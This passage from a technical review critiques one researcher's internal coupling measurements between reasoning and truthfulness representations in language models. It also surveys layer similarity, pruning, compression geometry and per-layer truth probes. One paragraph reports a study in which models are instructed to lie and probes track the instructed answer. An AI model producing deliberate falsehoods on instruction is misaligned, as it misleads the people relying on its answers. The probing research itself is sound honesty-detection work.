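For most other families, Amin gives one value per model, which he calls net coupling. In OPT it rises with size, from 0.514 at 125 million parameters to 0.876 at 13 billion. Amin covers the largest models in a companion paper, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which mostly correlates coding scores with science scores across 34 recent commercial and open models and contains little about truthfulness. In one section, however, he reports that internal coupling falls sharply in open models with 30 to 72 billion parameters.

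| Model | Reported internal coupling |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.514 |
| OPT-13B | 0.876 |
| OPT-30B | 0.356 |
| OPT-66B | 0.396 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.830 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.619 in one place; 0.830 in another, with 0.770 at the last layer |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.181 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.741 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.965 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.871 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.222 |
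| Llama-2-70B | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.195 |

Amin gives the most weight to the comparison between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Qwen2.5 has a coupling near zero at 1.5 billion parameters, while Qwen3 has 0.830 at 1.7 billion, and he attributes the difference to better training data. He concedes that the developers also changed other parts of the training, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. At the next size up, his conclusion depends on which of his two figures for Qwen2.5-7B is right. He reports that better data raised coupling by 0.12, from 0.619 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.741 in Qwen3-8B. But he also writes that Qwen2.5-7B has a coupling of 0.830 at every layer except the last, where it is 0.770. An average over those layers would lie between 0.770 and 0.830, so 0.619 must come from a different calculation. Compared with 0.830, Qwen3-8B's 0.741 would be a decline.

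He also describes Gemma-4-E4B's value of 0.871 as typical of ordinary models with 13 billion or more parameters, and attributes this to the design and training of the model, which has about four billion. OPT-13B does have almost the same value. But Gemma-3-4B, from the previous generation, has a higher value at the same size, and the early layers of Pythia-1B reach 0.960. A value of 0.871 is therefore weak evidence that a model resembles a larger one.

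In the companion paper, Amin distinguishes three layer patterns behind the weaker coupling in large models. In OPT, coupling drops near the output. In Llama and Qwen, it is weaker throughout the stack, and OLMo-2 has a reversed profile. He suggests that models of this size must encode more interactions between capabilities than they can represent compatibly. Only the OPT pattern resembles the bottleneck he proposes for Pythia. The models with the lowest coupling values are also among the widest, with 8,192 numbers per hidden state in Llama-2-70B against 2,048 in Pythia-1B, so a narrow output probably doesn't explain their low values.

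The methods appendix of the companion paper covers the benchmark analysis but gives no procedure for the internal values. This matters because a raw cosine of 0.2 is surprisingly low for averages of hidden states. Ethayarajh's average for single unrelated words in GPT-2's middle layers was about 0.6, and averaging over 16 prompts should raise it further. The largest models may have a smaller shared component, but a different token position, the lower numerical precision often used to fit large models into memory, or a different definition of coupling could also lower the values. A baseline of unrelated prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

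As internal coupling weakens, it also stops tracking the benchmark coupling that Amin wants to explain. He gives the coupling between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA as 0.003 in the tax phase, 0.34 above the critical size and 0.64 in the range where internal coupling collapses. The benchmark measure is therefore highest where the internal measure is among its lowest. Pythia-1B shows the opposite mismatch, with a benchmark coupling of −0.64 and a cosine above 0.8 at every depth he reports. He explains Pythia-1B by the output projection, but he would need a different explanation for the large models, whose scores rise together even though their internal states have supposedly become less compatible.

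At one point the two measures seem to share a scale. Amin uses a fit to the OPT models to derive a value of about 0.53 that coupling should settle towards. He writes that OPT-13B, at 0.876, is near this value, but in the companion paper he describes the same 0.876 as overshooting it.

### The rule for competing layers

To find out whether reasoning and truthfulness conflict inside a model, Amin compares single prompts instead of averages. He pairs each of the 16 reasoning prompts with each of the 16 truthfulness prompts, which gives 256 cosines per layer. He counts a layer as having competing representations if more than half of these cosines are below −0.5. He reports no such layers in 38 of the 40 models and concludes that the conflict must arise at the output.

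But hidden states rarely have a cosine below −0.5, which means an angle of more than 120 degrees, because any shared component pulls the vectors closer together. Even if the parts specific to reasoning and truthfulness were exactly opposite, the cosine would fall below −0.5 only if the shared component were less than 0.58 times as long as either of them. Differences between individual prompts make such a low cosine even less likely, because they usually push cosines towards zero rather than −1. Prompts on unrelated topics, such as recipes and weather reports, would probably also count as "not competing" in nearly all models. The result for the 38 models therefore provides little evidence that their representations of reasoning and truthfulness are compatible.

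Amin also gives a 95% interval of 84 to 99% for the share of models without competition, calculated as if the 40 models were independent, although many belong to the same family and share training data. A wider interval would not solve the problem with the threshold.

The prompts do not isolate reasoning or truthfulness, because the procedure Amin describes doesn't subtract a matched opposite from any of them. Differences in wording, topic and format therefore remain in the averages, even though he calls the prompts contrastive. The number of prompts is unclear. He gives 16 of each kind for the per-layer coupling, but he also writes that he evaluated all models on 100 prompts about facts, reasoning and ethics. The 256 comparisons in his rule fit only the smaller set (16 × 16), so he may have used the larger one for a separate analysis.

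### Heads and layers

Amin defines competition for layers but reports most of the results for attention heads. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own weights. A hidden state doesn't belong to any single head, so comparing heads requires a different vector, such as the part of the attention output that one head contributes. Amin's methods section doesn't name one.

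The reported percentages suggest that he counted something smaller than a layer. He describes Qwen2.5-7B as 99.7% cooperative. If one competing layer made up the other 0.3%, the model would need more than 300 layers, and no model in his sample has close to that many. The companion paper reports 75 "competing units" for OPT-30B, which has only 48 layers. Both figures make sense if he counted attention heads, but then the rule for layers does not explain how he classified the heads.

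The reported measurements for Pythia also vary with what was compared. In Pythia-1B, the cosines between layer averages run from 0.814 to 0.960. The values between heads range from 0.50 to 0.66 across the Pythia sizes. The value for the hidden states of Pythia-1B before the output projection is 0.725, lower than any value in the same model's profile. A further analysis of seven models from three families compares which tokens the heads attend to, and gives about 0.97.

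These numbers may be compatible, because averaging alone can produce large differences. If prompts have only the shared component in common, a cosine of 0.96 between averages of 16 prompts corresponds to about 0.60 between single prompts. It remains unclear which of these values should change if Amin's explanation is right.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the clearest exception to the general picture. *The Alignment Tax Is Not a Law of Nature* (Amin, 2026), an essay that summarises both papers, reports that 97% of this model's heads compete. Yet its net coupling is 0.025. If Amin's stated rule for layers also applied to heads, more than half of the prompt pairs in nearly every head would have cosines below −0.5, and the remaining pairs would have to average at least +0.55 to produce that net coupling. The prompts would have to split into two sharply different groups. A simpler explanation is that Amin used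 a less strict threshold for heads.

### The repeated value of 0.830

A cosine of 0.830 occurs suspiciously often. Amin reports it for Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B (where he describes the coupling as constant), and every layer of Qwen2.5-7B except the last. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so the cosine should change at least slightly between layers, as it does in Pythia.

A shared component could keep the cosine nearly constant within a model. Massive activations like those Sun, Chen and colleagues found in other models could dominate the cosine and hide the smaller changes in each layer. Their partial cancellation at the end would also fit the drop to 0.770 in Qwen2.5-7B. But massive activations would not explain why three models with different weights have the same cosine to three decimals. Something in the prompts or in the processing could be responsible, and nobody has yet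 shown which explanation is correct. Removing the largest dimensions and recomputing the profiles could test the massive-activation explanation.

### Differences between the two versions

The Pythia profiles differ between the first and second versions of the preprint. In the first version, the cosine for Pythia-1B fell from 0.881 to 0.856, a change of 0.025. In the second, it falls by 0.146 between the early layers and the last. For Pythia-410M, the cosine rose from 0.801 to 0.858 in the first version, but in the second it is nearly flat except for a low value at the last layer.

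The revision therefore changed the direction of one profile and made the decline in the other almost six times as large. The weights of the Pythia models are fixed and public, so the same prompts should give the same hidden states, apart from small rounding errors. The change could have come from different prompts, another token position, different normalisation or a different way of summarising the layers. In the second version, Amin writes that he took all profile measurements in 32-bit precision on a GPU and that they match a separate run on a CPU. This makes a numerical fault unlikely, but both runs would give the same misleading result if they used the same unsuitable prompts.

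The revision also gives a rough idea of how much the profiles depend on such choices. Pythia-1B's early-layer value rose by 0.079 between versions, almost as much as the model's final-layer drop from 0.911 to 0.814. The benchmark figures have been more stable. The correlation of −0.989 and the critical size of 3.5 billion already appear in an earlier dashboard from April 2026 (Amin, 2026, in *CAPE*).

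### Code, replication and Amin's own caveats

Amin states that he has released his code, data, steering tool and dashboard, and his essay names a GitHub repository. To reproduce the profiles, another researcher would need to know the exact 32 prompts, the token position, and whether he read the last hidden state before or after normalisation. Rerunning the smaller Pythia models would then take little computation, and the same script could be used to add the missing baseline of unrelated prompts.

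Nobody outside the project seems to have replicated the results, including the internal measurements, or published a reply. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Amin's paper had no comments and no linked models or datasets at the end of May 2026. His profile there in June listed the dashboard but no public datasets. ZEHEN Labs, which he founded, says both papers have been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The lack of replies is not evidence against the results, since the papers are only a few months old.

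Amin acknowledges some of the problems with the interpretation. He limits his claims to the benchmark pairs he tested. He also warns that dividing scores by model width, which he does in one of his arguments for the output bottleneck, can create a positive correlation where none exists. In the paper he calls the change at the critical size sharp, but on the dashboard he lists "crossover, not sharp transition" among the limitations, which better fits the wide interval for Pythia.

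Amin also names four findings that would weaken his claim, and writes that he has found none of them in 16 families. One is a family of at least five models, spanning 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, in which coupling never changes sign. Qwen3 nearly qualifies, since it has five models and no negative phase, but its smallest model has 0.6 billion parameters. Amin counts it as support because he expects carefully selected data to remove the negative phase. But if he can use training data to explain every family without a sign change, such a family can count against his claim only if he classifies its data before looking at the scores.

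Another is a model at the critical size with many competing heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which 97% of heads compete, may already be such a model. Its coupling of 0.025 is within the range of −0.1 to +0.1 that Amin uses to define the transition, but that range applies to benchmark coupling and 0.025 is an internal value. In one figure caption, he instead places the model in the "deep tax" phase. To settle this, he would have to report Qwen2.5's critical size, calculated from benchmark scores alone.

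## Similarity between neighbouring layers and the geometry of late layers

Amin compares two kinds of prompt at the same layer. Other researchers compare each layer with the next, or count the directions that hidden states occupy at each depth. They use ordinary text or benchmark questions, without labels for truth. Their results show how the last layers change hidden states in general, so a change at the end of Amin's profiles is evidence about reasoning and truthfulness only if it goes beyond this general effect.

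### Why neighbouring layers look alike

The usual measure of layer redundancy is the *adjacent-layer cosine*, the cosine between a token's hidden states before and after a layer, averaged over many tokens. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, subtract it from 1 to get a layer's *block influence*:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{\ell-1}\cdot h_\ell}{\lVert h_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert}\right].$$

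Residual connections make a low block influence likely whatever a layer computes, because each layer's output is its input plus an update. The effect grows with depth. Suppose the embedding and every update have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. After $\ell$ layers the residual stream has length $\sqrt{\ell+1}$, so the cosine similarity between layer $\ell$'s input and output is $\sqrt{\ell/(\ell+1)}$. That is 0.71 for layer 1, 0.95 for layer 10 and 0.98 for layer 32, even though every layer adds an update of the same length.

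Real models behave somewhat like this because most of them use a "pre-norm" design, in which each layer normalises its input before computing its update. The updates therefore don't get longer just because the stream has. Men and colleagues trained models with normalisation before and after each layer's computation and found higher adjacent-layer cosines in the pre-norm model. (The other model became unstable after about 26 billion tokens of training.)

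Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) provide the best curves for Pythia in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They computed the cosine between adjacent layers in six models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 10 million tokens. They first subtracted each layer's mean vector to remove the shared component. The cosine was still higher in the larger models, and hidden states grew longer with depth, as in the example above. They took the last layer's hidden states before the final normalisation, so the normalisation cannot have distorted the end of their curves.

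Lawson and colleagues also trained a single sparse autoencoder on all layers of each model, which rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Because neighbouring hidden states are so similar, the researchers expected a direction that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones. For a single token, however, many directions were active at only one layer. Two hidden states with high cosine similarity may therefore still differ in content. The autoencoder could account for some of these changes between layers, since it keeps only the 32 strongest directions at each layer and can drop a direction because others have become stronger.

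### Removing the most similar layers

Men and colleagues tested whether a model can do without the layers that change their input least. Using text from books, they ranked layers by block influence and deleted the lowest-ranked ones, with no further training. Deleting 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its average score on 13 benchmarks from 55.1 to 50.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, the full model scored 55.0. They report the score after deletion as 54.7 in their results table but 52.2 in their introduction.

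Deleting layers did much more damage when the model had to write. Removing layers with about 27% of Llama-2-7B's parameters lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. A model can evidently still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test after losing layers it needs to produce text.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers that changed the direction of the hidden state least. They measured this change as the angle between the hidden state entering a block and the one leaving it, at the last token of each text. After removing the block, they "healed" the model with a little fine-tuning. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2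 and 20% in Qwen models, and then fell abruptly to chance.

Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers probably store most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, and that models may not be using their deeper layers well. But the deeper layers do contribute something. After healing, the model's next-token prediction error rose slowly and steadily with every layer removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Removing layers also lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks much earlier than it lowers accuracy on MMLU.

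The last layer is an exception in both studies. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks including it had the largest or nearly the largest angles, and they advise never removing it. Men and colleagues removed parts of the last layer of Llama-2-7B and measured perplexity on 100 book excerpts. Perplexity reflects next-token error, so lower is better.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|
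| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention in the last layer | 7.65 |
| MLP in the last layer | 12.35 |
| The whole last layer | 13.37 |

They suggest that the last MLP works with the output projection as part of the classifier that chooses the next token. In the example with equal updates, the last layer would have the least influence, so residual connections alone do not explain its large effect.

For other layers, the cosine is only a rough guide to importance. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which layers to delete. With a quarter of the layers deleted and the model healed, choosing layers at random worked about as well as choosing them by cosine. With half deleted, the model kept 31.2% of its normalised performance when the layers were chosen by cosine, 20.5% when they were chosen at random, and 42.2% when they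 were chosen by their measured effect on accuracy. The researchers used the test set to decide when to stop healing, which may have raised all the healed scores.

Which layers look redundant can also depend on the objective used to identify them. A paper on computer-vision models, *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), cites work by Kim and colleagues (2026) in which the redundant layers of Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective. Some real redundancy may come from attention heads that direct most of their attention to the start-of-text token. According to *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), these heads are concentrated in deeper layers, and removing them hardly affects accuracy.

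### Counting directions with eigenvalues

An adjacent-layer cosine follows one token from layer to layer. Matrix entropy and effective rank describe how a whole set of hidden states spreads out at one layer. For a set whose matrix has eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is

$$S = -(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.64,$$

and the effective rank is $e^{0.64}$, or about 1.9.

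Haim and McNamee use a different count, the participation ratio $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. For the same eigenvalues it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because squaring gives the largest eigenvalue more weight. Centring has a larger effect than the choice of count. For example, suppose the hidden states of four tokens share a component of length 3, and each also has its own component of length 1, orthogonal to all the others. The uncentred matrix has eigenvalues 37, 1, 1 and 1 and an effective rank of 1.4. Subtracting the mean first gives an effective rank of 3. Two researchers could therefore report strong compression and no compression for the same hidden states if only one of them centred the data.

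### Intermediate layers as text embeddings

Skean and colleagues, who use the uncentred matrix, also tested each layer's hidden states as text embeddings (vectors that represent whole passages) in 32 tasks that involved classifying, clustering or reranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. An earlier paper, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), also used 32 tasks and found a gain of at least 2%. It also reports a correlation of −0.43 between a layer's entropy and its MMLU performance in Llama3-8B, so the more compressed layers tended to do better.

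Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the model's training task. Their comparison with image models gives this some support. In four vision transformers trained to classify images, fill in hidden patches or learn general image features, accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. A fifth, AIM, predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where its entropy dipped. However, AIM is only one model, and it differs from the others in more than its training task.

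Clustering and reranking depend on distances or angles between embeddings, so a few dimensions with very large values could also cause some of the last layer's decline, as they did in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests on word similarity.

Skean and colleagues found that the dip in entropy in the middle of the network was deeper in larger Pythia models, up to the one-billion-parameter model, and developed gradually during training. BERT, which reads text in both directions, had high entropy at all depths. Within a layer, the outputs of attention and the MLP were only mildly compressed, and entropy fell sharply once the model had added them to the residual stream. This fits the explanation of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues that a very long first-token vector in the stream causes much of the dip.

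### Compression and re-expansion in multiple-choice prompts

*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) is a larger study of 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families. Eliasof took prompts from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, centred each prompt's hidden states and computed their effective rank across its tokens. In 99.97% of nearly 20,000 combinations of prompt and model, the rank was lowest between the first and last layers. It then rose by 23 on average. Without centring, the minimum was between the first and last layers in only 86% of cases, and the average rise was 8. In Pythia-410M, the effective rank was nearly flat across layers before training, so the architecture alone does not produce the pattern.

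Entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct also starts high, falls, and rises again, according to *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026). The rise ends before the last layer, peaking around layer 27 of 32 in the Llama model and layer 28 of 36 in the Qwen model.

Eliasof interprets his profile as showing that the model first compresses the whole prompt, then uses the late layers to compare the candidate answers. The timing in Qwen2.5-7B is compatible with this, since the rank is lowest at a relative depth of about 0.11 and the hidden states give the most accurate answers at about 0.74. He also measured how strongly the tokens of different answers vary together, compared with tokens within the same answer. When he replaced the answers with meaningless placeholders of similar length, this ratio rose less in the late layers than it did with the real answers.

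But another of his controls counts against the comparison stage. He gave three models the same questions and answers and changed only the instruction, which was either to select an answer or to inspect the text. The late geometry did not differ reliably between the two instructions. If late layers were comparing candidates to choose one, the instruction to choose would presumably have made a difference. The late rise may just reflect what each token contributes to predicting the text after it.

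To test whether the compressed layers matter, Eliasof truncated the hidden states at one layer and let the model continue from there. He kept only the strongest quarter of the directions across token positions, for example 25 in a 100-token prompt. He tested Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks. Truncating at the layer of lowest rank reduced accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and the final ratio between answers by 0.12. The ratio fell more when he truncated within three layers of the lowest-rank layer than when he truncated six layers away.

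These results do not show that the minimum or the directions he removed are especially important. In an earlier sweep over layers, the greatest damage occurred within one layer of the minimum in only one of 12 settings. Gaussian noise of the same size damaged the ratio slightly more than truncation did, and truncation reduced accuracy more than every control in only two of 12 settings. Still, the loss of accuracy suggests that low-variance directions can contain information the model needs, even where the effective rank is low.

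Information about individual answers also remains after the compression. When Eliasof replaced one answer's hidden states at the bottleneck with another answer's, the new answer became the model's top choice in about 10% of cases.

The very long first-token vector could also explain part of Eliasof's profile. Centring does not remove it, because the average token vector is much shorter. Repeating the analysis without the first token would show how much of the profile remains.

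### Where compression occurs

The reported depths seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things.

| Study | Hidden states in the set | Measure | Depth profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | All tokens of one passage | Entropy, uncentred | Dip in the middle of Pythia-410M |
| Eliasof | All tokens of one multiple-choice prompt | Effective rank, centred | Minimum in the middle of Pythia-410M, but at 0.11 in Qwen2.5-7B |
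| Haim and McNamee | The final full stop of 1,000 passages | Participation ratio, vectors scaled to equal length | Rise and fall in the early layers, then level |

Haim and McNamee's early expansion is compatible with the compression in the other two rows, because they compared tokens from different passages, while Skean and colleagues and Eliasof compared tokens within one passage. If all the tokens in each of 100 passages lie on a single line, and the 100 lines are at right angles to one another, the effective rank is 1 within any passage but 100 across passages. A model can therefore merge the tokens of a prompt while keeping different prompts well apart.

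The difference between Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-7B is harder to attribute to method, because Eliasof used the same measure and prompt format for both. The minimum in Qwen2.5-7B is at a relative depth of 0.11. Its exact position is uncertain, because Eliasof sampled only nine depths, about three layers apart in a 28-layer model. But it is clearly much earlier than the middle, so "middle-layer compression" describes it poorly. Researchers cannot assume that compression found in one model family occurs at the same relative depth in another.

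### How late layers prepare the next token

Most of these papers favour the general explanation that late layers reorganise hidden states so that the output projection can select the next token. The importance of the last MLP in Llama-2-7B supports this explanation, as does the late improvement in the logit lens that Lombardo and colleagues measured. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary a prompt's content and its likely output separately.

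In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct the same reasoning and mathematics questions in English, Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi, and compared hidden states at the last token. The cosine similarity between versions of one question in two languages rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell in the final ones, while the similarity between different questions in one language fell and then rose again. So near the output, prompts with the same meaning move apart when the model has to answer them in different languages, and prompts with different meanings move closer when the answers share a language.

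They divide the network into layers that turn language into concepts, layers that reason, and layers that turn the result back into text. The reversal in the last layers is good evidence for the third stage. The evidence for a reasoning stage is weaker, because high cosine similarity between the representations of translations shows that the model represents their shared content, but not that it draws inferences from it.

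Shao and colleagues also call some later reasoning layers "idle" because their adjacent-layer cosine exceeds 0.95, as it does from layer 23 to layer 28 in one of their plots. But in the example with equal updates, every layer from the tenth onwards exceeds that threshold without being idle. Shao and colleagues suggest that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a small vision transformer, whose late layers were nearly alike when it had learned to sort images into 10 classes but still changed from one layer to the next when it had learned 1,000.

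Layers 23 to 28 also fall within the last third of the network, where Haim and McNamee found the strongest control over the output. They used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is", to which the answer is May. Shifting the hidden state of "March" towards that of another month changed the answer in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. They also shifted the last token's hidden state towards the average for prompts with a different predicted month, which worked mainly in the last third. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

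Part of this division follows from how attention works. Changing the word "March" can affect the answer only while later layers are still copying information from it to the last token, so the experiment shows when that information has moved. Although the experiment used only one kind of task, its result conflicts with the idea that late layers with a high adjacent-layer cosine do little, because small changes in direction in those layers can be enough to determine the next word.

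The direction of a hidden state matters more than its length in these late layers. Haim and McNamee could still change the predicted month by changing only the direction of the last token's hidden state, but changing only its length had little effect at any depth. Changing the length just before the output can have no effect, because the final normalisation in these models cancels the change. For tokens that differed from passage to passage, the angles between hidden states began to track differences in the model's predictions only in the late phase. In shuffled text, the angles had no consistent relationship to those differences.

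Next-token preparation could also explain the drop in coupling at the final layer in Amin's profiles. A researcher could test this with reasoning and truthfulness prompts that all have the same correct continuation, such as "yes". If the drop remained, and unrelated prompts with that continuation did not show it, next-token preparation would not be enough to explain it.

The reorganisation also does not seem to require a particularly narrow output projection. Haim and McNamee found the same late phase in Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 numbers per hidden state for 32,768 vocabulary entries, or one for every eight, compared with one for about every 25 in Pythia-1B. A narrow projection might still make the change larger, but researchers would have to vary the width while keeping the rest of the model and its training the same to find out.

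## Linear probes for truth at each layer

Researchers train a linear probe on labelled examples, so it can distinguish true statements from false ones, which neither Amin's cosine nor the adjacent-layer cosine can do. Training a probe at every layer shows how well the two classes can be separated at each depth, though the difference it detects may be something other than truth.

This kind of probing became common in 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states of true and false statements. These classifiers often worked best in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark used the simpler difference-in-means direction in the same year. In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler reported that a direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with a signal that depends on negation, so it can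 fail on a sentence such as "The city of Lyon is not in Peru". Adding negated statements to the training data separates the two signals.

### Training and scoring the probes

To probe Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled statements through the model and saves the last token's hidden state after every layer. At layer $\ell$ she fits a linear probe with weights $w_\ell$, which gives statement $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true. She chooses the weights and the offset to minimise

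$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w_\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the last term discourages large weights. She repeats this independently for each layer, so the probes at layers 10 and 20 may use unrelated directions even if they are equally accurate.

With 4,096 weights and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can separate almost any training set perfectly, including one with random labels. Only its performance on new examples is informative, and even that can mislead if the new examples resemble the old ones. Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* for this problem in 2019. The researcher gives each item a random label and uses that label wherever the item appears, so every sentence about Lyon might be labelled 1 and every sentence about Lima 0. A probe that does well on new sentences with these labels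 has memorised which label goes with each city. Its score on the real labels is meaningful only if it is much higher than its score on the random ones.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts on the correct side of a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.3, the true statement has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With a threshold of zero, accuracy is also 0.75. If every score rose by 3, accuracy would drop to 0.5, because all four statements would count as true, but the AUROC would stay the same. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and one near 0 means the probe ranks the statements almost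 perfectly in reverse.

### Peak layers and flat curves

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained such probes on three chat models, with each weight compressed to four bits so that the models fit on a small graphics card. The examples from TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA were questions with correct or incorrect answers, and HaluEval-QA also included a passage containing the relevant facts. The examples from FEVER were claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. The models did not write any of the answers. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False" after telling them to be honest, to lie, or giving neither instruction. Their probes predicted the answer that the instruction called for.

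In this table, the rows with an AUROC come from Aiersilan's linear probes. The other rows come from Long and colleagues, who measured accuracy and reported approximate peaks.

| Model | Examples | What the probe predicts | Peak layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | Correctness of a given answer | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | 0.914 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HaluEval-QA | Correctness of a given answer | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.998 |
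| Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER | Truth of a claim | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA | Correctness of a given answer | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.904 |
| Mistral-7B | HaluEval-QA | Correctness of a given answer | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | 0.998 |
| Mistral-7B | FEVER | Truth of a claim | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | Correctness of a given answer | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HaluEval-QA | Correctness of a given answer | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
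| Qwen2.5-7B | FEVER | Truth of a claim | 20 of 28 | 0.71 | 0.921 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Simple facts, affirmed or negated | Instructed answer | about 14 of 32 | 0.44 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Statements joined by "and" or "or" | Instructed answer | about 16 of 32 | 0.50 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B | Simple facts, affirmed or negated | Instructed answer | about 21 of 42 | 0.50 | – |

Most of the curves have no sharp peak, although the highest-scoring layers look fairly consistent and come later in the Qwen model than in the others. These curves rise through the early layers, level off and fall slightly near the output. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval-QA, the AUROC stays at about 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24, or from 0.38 to 0.75 of the depth, so small random differences determine which of these layers has the highest AUROC.

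Aiersilan also trained small neural networks as probes. On HaluEval-QA in Qwen2.5-7B, the linear probe peaked at layer 19 with an AUROC of 0.997, and the neural network peaked at layer 25 with 0.998. A difference of only 0.001 moved the peak by a fifth of the model's depth. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 0.01 in AUROC, so the signal they detect is close to linear. With the neural networks included, the high-scoring band runs from 40% to 90% of the depth.

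The test sets were also small, with 80 of each dataset's 400 examples used for testing and about half of those true. At that size, an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model, such as layer 15 in Llama, would lower AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with the best layer for each dataset. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise than the individual scores because all layers use the same test examples, but a gap of 0.02 is still weak evidence about where the truth signal is strongest. The highest of 33 scores also tends to overstate how well that layer would do on new data.

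The range of layers where probes perform about equally well would summarize the results better than a single peak layer. The layer where probe accuracy first rises is even more informative, because a signal can remain readable long after the model has computed it.

These results may not apply to much larger models. Long and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B's answers but ran their layer-by-layer probes only on the two smaller models in the table. When told to lie, the 70B model still gave the correct verdict on 60% of simple affirmative statements, compared with 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. Since the two models respond differently to the same instruction, their layer-by-layer probe results could differ too.

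### Averaging over all layers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained a probe at every layer of six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using three sets of labelled statements (HaluEval2, TrueFalse and HELM). In all 18 combinations of model and dataset, an unweighted average of all the layers' scores beat the best single layer, chosen on the training data, by between 0.55 and 5.15 percentage points of AUROC. This suggests that no single layer held most of the information about truth, since a detector that read only that layer should have been hard to beat.

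They chose a layer separately on each of five training splits. The table gives the relative depth of the layer chosen most often and, in brackets, the number of different layers chosen.

| Model | HaluEval2 | TrueFalse | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.59 (3) | 0.59 (1) | 0.41 (3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 (2) | 0.69 (2) | 0.44 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 (3) | 0.71 (1) | 0.18 (5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 (3) | 0.94 (3) | 0.96 (4) |
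| Mistral-Small-24B | 1.00 (2) | 0.93 (4) | 0.48 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.72 (2) | 0.95 (1) | 0.67 (4) |

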